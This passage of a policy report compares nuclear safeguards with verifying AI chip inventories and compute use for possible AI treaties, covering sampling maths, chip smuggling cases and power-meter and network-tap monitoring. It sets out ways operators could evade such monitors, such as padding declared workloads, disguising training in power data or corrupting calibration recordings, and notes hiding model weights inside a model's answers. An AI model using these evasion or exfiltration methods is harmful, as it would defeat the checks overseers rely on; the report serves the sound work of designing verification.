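As a way of detecting breaches, the system worked in all these cases. Inspectors cannot punish a state; their job is to warn other governments in time to act. In 2002, their warning came almost four years before North Korea's first nuclear test. In a joint statement in September 2026, published by the UK government as *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the four Western powers likewise said that the IAEA's staff had done their job and it was time for the Board to do the same.

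However, safeguards are also supposed to deter, and for that a state has to expect that something costly will happen if inspectors catch it. In a simple model, a state is deterred if

p × L > G

where p is the detection probability, L is the cost of the response the state expects, and G is what it gains from the breach. When a state announces that it is removing the cameras, p is already 1. Better seals and cameras could not have changed the decision, because only L was still open. A seal can therefore deter a secret diversion while doing little to stop a state that no longer minds being seen.

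Governments also learn less from a warning that monitoring has stopped than from a warning of diversion. In North Korea the difference was small, since a state that cuts the seals on spent fuel and expels the inspectors probably wants the plutonium. In Iran, the lack of access could mean a secret weapons effort or uranium lying untouched in a blocked tunnel, and governments have to choose a response without knowing which.

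The Board was slow to refer Iran to the Security Council. It found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 but put off the referral then, and again in September and November 2025 and March 2026. In June 2026 it passed another resolution, also titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions, but still did not refer the case. The referral came 15 months after the finding. The Western powers argue that this patience brought no improvement. But Iran had responded to the Board's criticism in 2022 by removing cameras, and to its November 2025 resolution by cancelling the Cairo agreement, so members who wanted to keep the remaining access had some reason to hesitate.

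Iran did face serious consequences outside the Board. UN sanctions returned in 2025, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in two separate campaigns. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known working enrichment plants, which no resolution had achieved. They made L large in the end, but they also ended the inspections that had kept track of the 60% uranium, so the agency knew less about the material that mattered most.

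The Security Council is unlikely to add much. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) contrasts the latest referral with the one in 2006, when the Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it refused. This time Russia and China, which can each veto any resolution, joined Iran in stating that the referral had no legal basis.

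## Can AI chips be counted as nuclear items are?

Iran's centrifuges are hard to account for partly because the IAEA has no independent count of those made since 2021. Advanced AI chips are in a better position because a handful of companies design and make them and keep records of what they sell. An agency with the right powers could track new chips much as the IAEA tracks fuel assemblies, and it would need few spot checks. The weak point is the opening inventory, because millions of AI chips are already in use, no central register shows where they are, and smugglers have moved many of them.

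### The books for a chip

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes the most detailed version of chip accounts. Under its hypothetical treaty, each state would report the location, specifications and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip, along with the machines that make them. Owners could keep data-centre chips only in production plants, data centres, warehouses and sites that destroy old chips, or for a limited time in transit. Baker offers this to show that methods from nuclear arms control could verify such a treaty, not as a policy recommendation.

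The table sets out how each step of nuclear accountancy could carry over.

| Nuclear accountancy | Equivalent for chips | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: uranium pure enough for fuel or enrichment | Output of the plants that fabricate and package chips | A plant could understate its output |
| Material balance area | A data centre, warehouse or chip plant | Some chips may be in places nobody declared |
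| Number on a fuel assembly | Serial number, or a secret key stored in the chip | Someone can copy a number or extract a key |
| Receipts and shipments | Sales, transfers and moves between sites | Resellers and front companies can hide the real user |
| Measured discard: material measured and thrown away | A failed or retired chip | An operator could report a working chip as scrap |
| Physical inventory | A count, with tests of a random sample | Inspectors may see dummies, or the same chips twice |

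Suppose a data centre starts the year with 100,000 chips, receives 20,000, sends 5,000 to another site and scraps 2,000. According to its books, it should have 113,000. If inspectors find 112,400, the count is 600 short, and measurement error can't explain the gap as it could at a reprocessing plant. There may still be an innocent explanation, such as a delivery recorded twice.

Chips are harder to count at the fabrication plant, which makes many at once on a disc of silicon called a wafer, because some of them don't work. If 1,000 wafers carry 60 chips each, and the plant reports that 40% are faulty when only 35% are, it has 3,000 undeclared working chips. A reprocessing plant could hide plutonium in a similar way by overstating the amount in its waste. To detect this, Baker suggests putting instruments on the chip-making machines, monitoring the plant's purchases of materials and watching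 what leaves the site. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, add that inspectors could estimate a plant's maximum output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns. The count becomes reliable once a packaging plant has turned each working piece of silicon into a finished chip.

Retired chips are easier to deal with than nuclear waste, partly because chips become obsolete and plutonium doesn't. Inspectors could watch them being destroyed, or, as Baker suggests, the treaty could require owners to store them until they are obsolete.

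Baker would also require sites to hold each chip for a minimum period between receiving it and shipping it on, to stop operators from falsely claiming that whichever chip an inspector asks for has just left.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, divide the task into two stages. An agency first locates the chips, through declarations and inspections or by monitoring the plants that make them, which corresponds to accountancy. It then keeps them under watch with cameras or secure hardware, which corresponds to continuity of knowledge. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to find. Developers may also become able to train one model across many smaller sites, in which case an agency that watched only the largest buildings would miss some of the relevant chips.

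### Why Krawec rates the idea as hard to carry out

Krawec assesses the AI counterpart of each IAEA tool for technical, institutional and political feasibility, and for how soon it could be used. Krawec discusses three of the tools in detail and finds the inventory the least feasible.

| IAEA tool | Proposed AI counterpart | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Database of news, trade reports, papers and other open sources | A public database on AI models and hardware | High: researchers could build it without anyone's permission |
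| Voluntary reporting by states | Developers publish more, such as summaries of their compute use | Medium: depends on companies' goodwill |
| Physical inventory listing | A confidential "Hardware Inventory Report" for each data centre | Low: needs a central body that can demand it |

A Hardware Inventory Report would list the chips in use at a data centre, along with its other processors, servers, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment. Most of this information isn't needed to account for the chips, but it could help inspectors check the declared number of chips. For example, a site that declared 10,000 chips but had cooling for 30,000 would need to explain the difference.

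Krawec calls the idea conceptually sound. The rating is low because no international authority could compel developers or data centre operators to submit such a report, so it is not evidence that counting chips is technically difficult. A government that controls exports could demand a partial report without a new agency, and the United States is considering this.

### How many chips would inspectors have to check?

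The IAEA's sampling rule works for chips without any change. Suppose a state declares 100,000 chips, of which 1,000 are missing or fake, and inspectors want a 95% chance of finding at least one of these. The rule gives

100,000 × (1 − 0.05<sup>1/1,000</sup>) = 299.1

so they check 300 chips.

| Missing or fake chips among 100,000 | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
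| 10,000 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 300 |
| 100 | 2,952 |
| 10 | 25,887 |

Baker uses a slightly different formula, which allows inspectors to draw the same chip twice. It gives nearly the same answers, about 298 checks if 1,000 chips are missing and 2,994 if 100 are missing.

These samples are small compared with the one for the spent-fuel pond, where inspectors had to test 342 of 500 assemblies. A large training run needs many AI chips, so a violator has to take many, which makes at least one of them easy to find.

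The number of chips that should count as significant is unsettled. Baker's cost estimates assume that a serious violation requires using 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year. Scher and Thiergart worry about sites with around 5,000 chips that could each contribute to a shared training run. A treaty would also have to lower the number as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing, whereas the significant quantity for plutonium can stay at 8 kg.

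Inspectors also need more checks as the stock of chips grows. If the same 1,000 chips were missing from 10 million instead of 100,000, they would need about 29,900 checks. In an extreme case with 2.5 billion chips, Baker finds that 58,000 to 580,000 checks a year would give a 90% chance of detecting a serious violation. Baker estimates that the IAEA checks about 25,000 seals and 140,000 other items a year, though the second figure is a rough guess. Even the top of that range is therefore within about four times the IAEA's current workload.

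The checks wouldn't disrupt a data centre much. Baker assumes, cautiously, that examining one chip puts 100 out of use for a day. At a site with 100,000 chips, 300 checks would then take up 30,000 chip-days, or 0.08% of the year's total.

### What a check has to establish

All these figures assume that inspectors can recognise a fake. A US criminal case involving equipment from the server maker Super Micro Computer suggests that this assumption can fail badly. In August 2025 the company's compliance team counted 2,107 servers. Prosecutors allege that these were non-working dummies and that the real equipment had already gone to China, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors also say that a recording from that December shows people using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers on the eve of a US Commerce Department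 inspection. A Taiwanese broker has pleaded guilty in the case, and a Super Micro co-founder has pleaded not guilty. Neither Super Micro nor the chip designer Nvidia is a defendant.

If the allegations are right, a larger sample wouldn't have helped, because the test itself couldn't tell a dummy from a server. A useful check has to establish at least four things:

- **The chip works and is of the declared type.** Inspectors can have it run a standard calculation and time the result. A dummy can't do this, and an older or weaker chip would take too long.
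- **It is the particular chip in the books.** A printed number is easy to copy. A better method uses a secret key inside the chip. The inspector sends a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's list.
- **It is in the room.** A fake could pass the random number over a network to the real chip somewhere else and return its answer, so inspectors would have to disconnect the device first.
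- **Nobody has altered it.** This matters if a treaty requires chips to have certain security features, and it may take a laboratory to be sure.

Scher and Thiergart point out that someone who extracts a chip's key can make another device pass for that chip. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of their work warns that current chip security is not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from doing this. An inspector who is physically present can partly compensate by combining the key with the timed calculation, since the attacker would then also need comparable hardware. If the full test still missed a fake 20% of the time, inspectors would need 374 checks instead of 300, and if it missed every fake, no number of checks would be enough.

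Wasil and colleagues cite the IAEA's numbered, tamper-evident seals as the main precedent for inspecting hardware in this detail. A seal on a server rack could avoid the need for repeated checks, as a seal on a fuel store does. But data centre staff frequently replace failed parts, so the seal would have to record each opening and the operator would have to explain it.

Random checks of the declared list also can't find chips missing from it. If a state declares 100,000 chips and secretly holds another 20,000, every check can still pass. Baker therefore adds a separate inspection for undeclared items, in which inspectors count the chips in server rooms, read the identifiers of some of them and look in rooms that supposedly contain none. Other inspectors watch the exits so that nobody can move chips ahead of the search.

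### What is easier than for nuclear material, and what is harder

Chips can be counted individually without being weighed or dissolved, which avoids the measurement errors that limit accountancy at plants like Rokkasho. Unlike plutonium oxide, a chip can also identify itself. Chip production is much more concentrated than uranium mining and processing. As of 2024, fewer than 20 plants fabricated cutting-edge AI chips, and they depend on lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Building another such plant in secret would be very hard, at least for some years.

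The biggest disadvantage is that chips emit no telltale radiation. An AI server in a crate looks like any other server, so inspectors would have to open the crate or scan it. Baker notes that there is also no obvious counterpart to environmental sampling for chips. Large data centres give off heat, and Wasil and colleagues think infrared satellite images could help find them. An operator could try to avoid detection by building underground, releasing the heat into a large body of water or spreading the chips over smaller sites.

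Ownership is also more complicated for chips. Relatively few organisations may legally hold a fuel assembly, whereas companies routinely buy, lease and resell servers. Someone would have to report each transfer as an inventory change, and a reseller with a few hundred servers doesn't have the accounting staff of a nuclear plant.

### How many chips are already off the books?

Nobody knows how many AI chips are diverted, and the available figures vary a lot in quality. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a US advocacy group, cites an estimate that smugglers and other intermediaries diverted 140,000 advanced chips, worth $5–7 billion, to China in 2024. The group uses the figure to argue for a law on chip tracking, so it has some interest in a high number.

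Court cases provide firmer evidence, though of a smaller amount. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) covers US prosecutions filed between November 2025 and October 2026. One California businessman alone is accused of helping to smuggle over $300 million worth of servers, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. At the price per chip that the 2024 estimate implies, about $36,000 to $50,000, $974 million would buy roughly 19,000 to 27,000 chips. That is less than a fifth of the estimate for 2024 alone. The estimate may be too high, or prosecutors may have found only a small part of the trade.

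In the cases Faisal describes, a front company bought the chips legally from a US supplier, the paperwork named a buyer who never took delivery, and a broker in Southeast Asia sent the shipment on to China. The supplier's record of the first sale was therefore accurate but no help in finding the chips. EconoTimes adds that a Houston warehouse allegedly replaced Nvidia's markings with an invented brand name.

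Insiders may also be involved. In August 2026 prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people over 130 Nvidia B300 servers and called a senior Nvidia manager the "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). The prosecutors allege that 74 of the servers entered China. An inventory that relies on manufacturers' records would need some protection against their own staff.

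Chips can also change hands without forged labels. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that a CBS News investigation found some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to other firms in Southeast Asia. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need a licence unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. That exception may still allow some of these transfers.

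Records of chip sales can be wrong even at the fabrication plant. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the Chinese company Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's advanced semiconductors. TSMC would have counted those chips correctly but recorded the wrong customer.

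An agency could try to reconstruct the opening stock by comparing production records with declared holdings, as inspectors did with South Africa's uranium. Suppose manufacturers' records showed 10 million chips sold and states declared 9.5 million. The missing 500,000 would include smuggled chips, but also chips that had been scrapped, were in transit or had owners who never reported them. The agency would learn how large the problem could be, but not which state had the chips.

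Untracked chips, unlike untracked plutonium, would become less of a problem over time. If the agency tracked every new chip from the factory, the untracked ones would gradually wear out and make up a smaller share of the world's computing power. Wasil and colleagues suggest phasing out this "legacy hardware" or retrofitting it with security features. Until then, a state with a large hidden stock could use it.

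### Can chips report their own location?

Location checks could keep an inventory up to date between inspections. In the delay-based version, a trusted server sends a message to the chip and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 km away and can't be in mainland China. A cheat can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer, because that would require a faster signal.

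This could make inspections much more efficient. Suppose 98,500 of a state's 100,000 chips respond from the right region and 1,500 do not respond. Those 1,500 may be broken, switched off, disconnected for security or missing. If 100 of them are missing, inspectors who sample only the unresponsive group need 45 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, compared with 2,952 if they sample the whole stock. They would still have to check some of the chips that responded, in case someone had extracted the keys.

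*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) compares this method with its alternatives. Delay checks are relatively cheap but reveal little about chips in transit or in a warehouse, where most of the smuggling cases took place. On-site inspections work well but take a lot of labour. Video tours cost less, but an operator could stage them or fake them with AI. Avellar suggests using delay checks first and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. The US export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, is short of money and has outdated technology, so private auditors might have to do much of the work, but no system for accrediting them exists yet.

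People disagree about whether chip-tracking technology is ready. Dorsey's Heritage Foundation commentary, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026), points to a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association has called tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports Representative Bill Foster's claim that Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him it could implement the mandates. Nvidia has not confirmed this. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location checks would be unreliable at scale and could give attackers a new way in.

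Much of this disagreement depends on whom the checks are meant to stop. Against a smuggler, a check can be worthwhile even if it only raises the cost of cheating, as Avellar argues. Checks under a treaty between major powers have to withstand a government that can spend billions of dollars on extracting keys, and a demonstration on chips whose owners cooperate is weak evidence that they would.

### What US law would add

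The proposed Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for detecting illegal diversion. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, listed it among three chip bills expected to be added to the annual defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the chip measures (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), but by 4 December Congress had neither released the final text nor passed the bill.

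The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee approved in March 2026 would allow something close to the inventory report that Krawec thought infeasible for now. Its acceptable mechanisms, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), include "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the buyer's approved destination. The Commerce Department could instead require another mechanism, such as location signals. Rehman objects that "periodic" does not mean random, so an operator might have time to prepare. If the hair-dryer episode happened as prosecutors allege, the operator prepared with one evening's notice.

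The March text applies to chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, and it gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. It would therefore not cover chips that stay in the United States, or chips already abroad that are not re-exported or transferred. If the bill became law in December 2026 with that deadline, another year's exports could add to the stock of untracked chips before the first mandatory check.

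## Can the use of compute be accounted for as nuclear material is?

Even a perfect inventory of chips would not show whether anyone had broken a limit on AI training, because a chip can do forbidden work without leaving its rack. Inspectors would also need an account of what the chips computed, which an agency could draw up much like a nuclear material balance. But two recent estimates suggest that about 6% of the computing could stay hidden even with strong checks, and at one large data centre that is enough for a training run above some proposed limits. Inspectors also can't remeasure a past computation.

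### A balance of chip-hours

For compute, the material balance area would be a data centre and the unit would be the chip-hour:

available chip-hours = declared workloads + idle time + downtime + unexplained remainder

Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, which supply 72 million chip-hours over 30 days. The operator declares 65 million chip-hours of work, 4 million idle and 1.56 million lost to repairs. That leaves 1.44 million chip-hours, or 2% of the total, unexplained. This remainder corresponds to material unaccounted for (MUF) in nuclear accountancy.

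If each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, it performs 1.44 × 10<sup>18</sup> an hour. The chips could therefore have performed about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations during the month's unexplained hours. At that monthly rate, the total for a year would be 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

The best-known threshold for large training runs is 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which a US executive order used from 2023 until its repeal. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the AI company Anthropic called the same figure a starting point when it supported a California law, SB 53. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended 10<sup>25</sup> instead. The table shows how long this data centre would take to reach each figure using only unexplained chip-hours.

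| Unexplained share | Operations in a year | Time to reach 10<sup>25</sup> | Time to reach 10<sup>26</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 19 months | 16 years |
| 2% | 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 5 months | 4 years |
| 6% | 7.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 7 weeks | 16 months |

A 2% remainder is therefore tolerable under the higher threshold but far too large under the lower one. The amount of compute in that 2% also grows with the number of chips. A state with ten such data centres could reach 10<sup>26</sup> in about five months if it could combine the hidden work into one training run.

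The available chip-hours are easier to establish than any quantity at a reprocessing plant, since they are the number of chips multiplied by the time elapsed. The errors come from the figures for how those hours were used, which start out as the operator's own records. Under the 3.3 rule from the accountancy section, reliably detecting 10<sup>25</sup> hidden operations in a year at this site would require a standard error of about 0.24% of capacity. That is close to what the IAEA expects of an enrichment plant, but compute accounting has no comparable operating record.

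### What operators could log, and what they could pad

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a fairly complete accounting system for AI companies that want to prove they are slowing down. For every job, a company would log the chip-hours, chip type, time, user, and model or code involved. It would convert different chips into a common unit, sort the jobs by purpose and estimate how much compute was idle. It might publish the totals every two weeks, after an outside auditor had checked them.

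In Dean and Larsen's example, 64% of compute goes on research to make models more capable, 19% on serving customers and 7% is idle. At the 100,000-chip site, 7% is about 5 million chip-hours a month, so inspectors would have to check that chips reported as idle were idle. They accept that their basic method would not withstand a determined cheat. They think extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%, though this is an estimate and not a test result.

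Anthropic has taken a step in this direction with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which reports how the company divides its compute and announces plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems. Lifland's *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) argues that nearly every limit on AI research needs accounts like these, since a company could otherwise do the prohibited work on compute that nobody monitors.

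An operator who cheated carefully would leave no compute unaccounted for. If the operator declares 10 million chip-hours for a job that needs only 9 million, the books balance and the other 1 million hours can be used for something else. This is close to what the IAEA calls "diversion into D", where the operator lists plutonium that is no longer there. Inspectors can detect this kind of diversion only by checking the declared item itself.

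That check is difficult because even honest figures are uncertain. Scher and Thiergart give the example of recomputation, in which chips repeat some calculations to save memory. A developer might declare a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations when the chips actually performed 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. If inspectors routinely allowed for that much repetition, an operator who avoided recomputation could hide 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, more than the 2% remainder would amount to over two months. Inspectors would need a way to predict how efficiently a given job should run on a given cluster. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the unsolved research problems.

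### A past computation cannot be remeasured

Plutonium lasts for thousands of years, so if inspectors lose sight of a can of it for a month, they can measure it when they return. Even in Iran, inspectors who regained access could still weigh and sample whatever uranium was there.

A finished computation leaves behind heat, an electricity bill and perhaps a file. After a training run, the file holds the model's weights, which are the numerical settings that training adjusted. It may fit on a few portable drives, so failing to find it proves very little. If inspectors did find it, they could test what the model can do, but they couldn't determine from the file how many operations the training took or which chips performed them.

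Gaps in monitoring therefore matter much more. The 100,000 chips need just under three days to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations and about 29 days to perform 10<sup>26</sup>. If a camera at a spent-fuel pond fails for three days, inspectors at worst have to take some extra measurements. At this data centre, the same gap could hide a whole training run at the lower threshold, and inspectors could not determine on a later visit whether it had taken place. Continuity of knowledge has to come from evidence collected at the time, as it does for a welded dry cask.

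An agency could treat every chip-hour in a gap in the sensor data as unexplained. That would be harsh on an operator whose sensor broke by accident, but it would encourage operators to keep backups running. Without a rule like this, a state could hide a three-day run by blaming the gap on a technical fault.

### Fixing the records in advance

Records made at the time are useful only if the operator can't rewrite them later. A common way to detect changes is a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one character of the file produces a different code, and the code does not reveal what the file contains. An operator could send the agency a hash of its logs, code and saved models every night. If inspectors later asked for the records of 14 April, they could calculate the hash again and compare it with the one the agency received that night.

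This resembles the "mailbox" declarations that the IAEA recommends for reprocessing plants and has the same limit. If the hash function is sound, a matching hash proves that nobody has changed the record since that night, but the record may have been false from the start.

An independent device could collect some of the evidence instead. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a network tap that intercepts every link between a data centre and the outside world and stores only hashes of the traffic. Inspectors could then check whether the requests and answers an operator presents match the traffic that passed through. The design mainly makes it harder to get the results of hidden work out of the building, and does not directly prevent the work itself. Keeping the results in is also difficult, because people can conceal information inside ordinary-looking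 messages.

### Running part of the work again

The closest substitute for a second measurement is to repeat some of the work. During a long training run, developers regularly save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. Inspectors could choose a checkpoint at random, use the operator's recorded data and code to rerun the next stretch of training on chips they trust, and compare the result with the next checkpoint.

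Inspectors would have to repeat only a small part of the declared computation. Suppose the operator divides its 65 million declared chip-hours into 100,000 segments of 650 hours each, and 5,000 of them are false. Under the IAEA's sampling rule, repeating 60 random segments gives a 95% chance of including at least one false segment. That takes 39,000 chip-hours, or about 54 chips running for a month. If only 500 segments were false, inspectors would have to repeat 598 segments, which would take about 540 chips running for a month.

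The same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips, or when the operator splits it among chips differently, because computers round numbers at each step. Inspectors therefore have to accept small discrepancies, and an operator who cheats can try to keep discrepancies small enough to be accepted.

For inference, the running of a finished model, tests suggest that the tolerance can be quite tight. A language model normally picks each word, or piece of a word, at random from a weighted list of candidates. If the operator has to use random numbers fixed in advance, a separate server can work out how plausible each pick was. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) tested this on four models as a way to stop thieves from hiding a model's weights in its answers. On one of them, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check cut the information a thief could smuggle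 out to less than 0.5% of what it had been, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. Stealing a one-terabyte model would then take over 200 days instead of about one.

That is good evidence that inspectors could check whether the answers a company claims to have served were genuine. It is weaker evidence about training, where small differences can build up from step to step. Baker and colleagues also consider it an open problem to detect dishonest code and data designed to pass a partial re-run.

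Re-running a declared job also shows only that it produces the declared result. It does not show how many hours the job originally took, or whether the chips did anything else during that time. In nuclear terms, this is like verifying the listed items without establishing that they account for all the material.

### Seals, cameras and network taps

At a data centre, seals and cameras could do much of what they do at a spent-fuel store. A seal on a rack would show whether anyone had opened it to swap chips or change the wiring, and a camera in the server hall would show who had been there. Neither would reveal that the chips had started running a different program, because new instructions arrive over the existing network connection. Their main use may be to protect other monitoring equipment, such as a power meter, which the operator could otherwise bypass with a second cable.

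A network tap is a closer counterpart to a radiation monitor at a doorway, because it detects what passes through. Large training runs require chips to exchange huge amounts of data, so a tap between the chips could give much more direct evidence of training than a tap on the links to the outside world. Such a tap could also expose trade secrets, which industrial states also feared from nuclear inspectors in 1970. Baker and colleagues propose analysing the intercepted data on small clusters of chips that all parties have vetted and physically secured, so that inspectors receive the result of a check but not the data.

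A data centre is easiest to verify when it is switched off. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, argues in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, because the tools for checking workloads aren't ready. A hall without power is much like a sealed store, and inspectors and satellites could do much of the checking. Better tools would allow the data centres to run again.

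### What a power meter can detect

Power sensors have the advantage of staying outside the operator's hardware. Recent tests suggest they are better at recognising training than at measuring how much computing was done.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current sensor to the supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. A statistical model was fitted to the readings from permitted work, in this case inference and idling, and raised an alarm at anything else, so it needed no examples of cheating. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. In continuous monitoring, it detected all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

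That is an excellent result for one chip, but at the same false-alarm rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors would have to look for alarms on many chips at once, which a large training run ought to cause. Kimpson also used a small model and did not test the detector against a cheat who adapts to it.

The more worrying weakness is that the monitor depends on recordings of permitted work, which someone has to make on the operator's own chips. When the recordings left out idling, the monitor was in alarm almost constantly while the chip was idle, so the mistake was obvious. But when Kimpson mixed 18 windows of training, a minute and a half in total, into the 340 windows that set the alarm level, the monitor completely missed one kind of disguised training, and no alarm revealed the error. An agency would have to supervise these recordings as closely as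 the calibration of a tank at Rokkasho.

A meter on the whole building's power supply would be much simpler to install. Large training runs alternate between calculating and exchanging data about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a fairly regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents software that follows this rhythm and tests it on simulated data. The software detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. Of eight ways to hide training, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step was effective against it. At its strongest, this method hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the software still caught at least 87% of such runs over a full day. In small-scale training experiments, hiding this way required 93–267% more compute to reach the same result.

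The cheat would have to use two to four times as many chip-hours, which could be a real deterrent. However, the software detects a rhythm rather than training itself, so other work with a similar cycle would also set it off. It hasn't been tried on a real data centre.

Measuring the amount of computing is much harder, because the energy per operation depends on choices the operator makes. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this energy on Nvidia A100 chips. Declared work in a common 16-bit number format used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, depending mainly on the numbers being multiplied. Hidden work in a simpler 8-bit format could use as little as 0.51 picojoules per operation. If inspectors have to accept any value in the declared range, an operator who uses as little energy as possible on the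 declared work saves up to 1.09 picojoules per operation, enough for about two hidden operations.

Time then limits the hidden work before energy does. In the worst case, declared work takes 42% of the chip's time and hidden work takes the other 58%. The hidden work uses the 8-bit format, which runs twice as fast, so it comes to 1.16 times the most the chip could have done in the declared format. Possibly no real schedule reaches this upper limit, but one that Kimpson and colleagues constructed hid at least 0.41 times the declared-format maximum.

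If inspectors could also repeat the declared work under the same conditions and impose other restrictions, the limit dropped to 0.059. That is close to Dean and Larsen's 6%, although the two figures are unrelated. If each chip's full capacity is 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, 5.9% of the example site's capacity would be about 7.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations a year. Neither estimate supports a remainder as low as the 2% in the opening example.

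### How two reports combine the measures

Baker and colleagues divide the task into two parts that match the IAEA's correctness and completeness. Inspectors have to check that declarations of compute use are accurate and the declared uses follow the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres. Their report covers activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, and draws on 18 expert interviews. It proposes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance alone if fully built.

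| Layer | Nearest nuclear practice | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Electronic seals that authenticate their data | Some versions are already common | Designs that withstand a state, and replacements for insecure chips |
| Network taps | Monitors at doorways | Designs | Suitable hardware, and software to compare traffic with declarations |
| Power and other physical sensors | Process monitoring | Tests on single chips, and simulations | Tamper-proof enclosures, and trusted clusters for re-running work |
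| Whistleblower programmes | Defectors and other insiders | Could begin soon | Evidence of how well they work |
| Interviews with staff | Interviews in South Africa | Could begin soon | A reliable way to detect lies |
| National intelligence | Satellite images and tips from governments | In use for other purposes | A way for other states to check the claims |

Only the three technical layers could produce a balance of chip-hours, and Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters will be able to get around them until research makes substantial progress. The three layers that depend on people and intelligence are available sooner and are closer to what exposed most of the six nuclear non-compliance cases.

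The protection six layers give depends on whether they fail separately, as it does with dual C/S. Baker and colleagues call the layers largely independent, but network taps and power sensors would both rely on trusted clusters to analyse their data, so someone who compromised those clusters might defeat both layers. A small, loyal team could likewise weaken both whistleblowing and interviews.

Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a narrower scheme in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report. Every relevant data centre would have single-purpose verification hardware, and confidential checks could run in one data centre that all parties have inspected and trust. They assume that developers can spread training across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, and that militaries will use AI for secret work that a treaty also has to cover.

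Even so, they conclude that rules on data-centre computing are unverifiable today but that states could verify them after five years of serious effort. The assessment of today looks sound, and the 2026 tests haven't changed it, since they involved single chips or simulated data. The five-year estimate is harder to judge because it depends on governments paying for equipment before they have a treaty that needs it, and on that equipment withstanding attacks that nobody has yet tried.

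### A significant quantity that keeps shrinking

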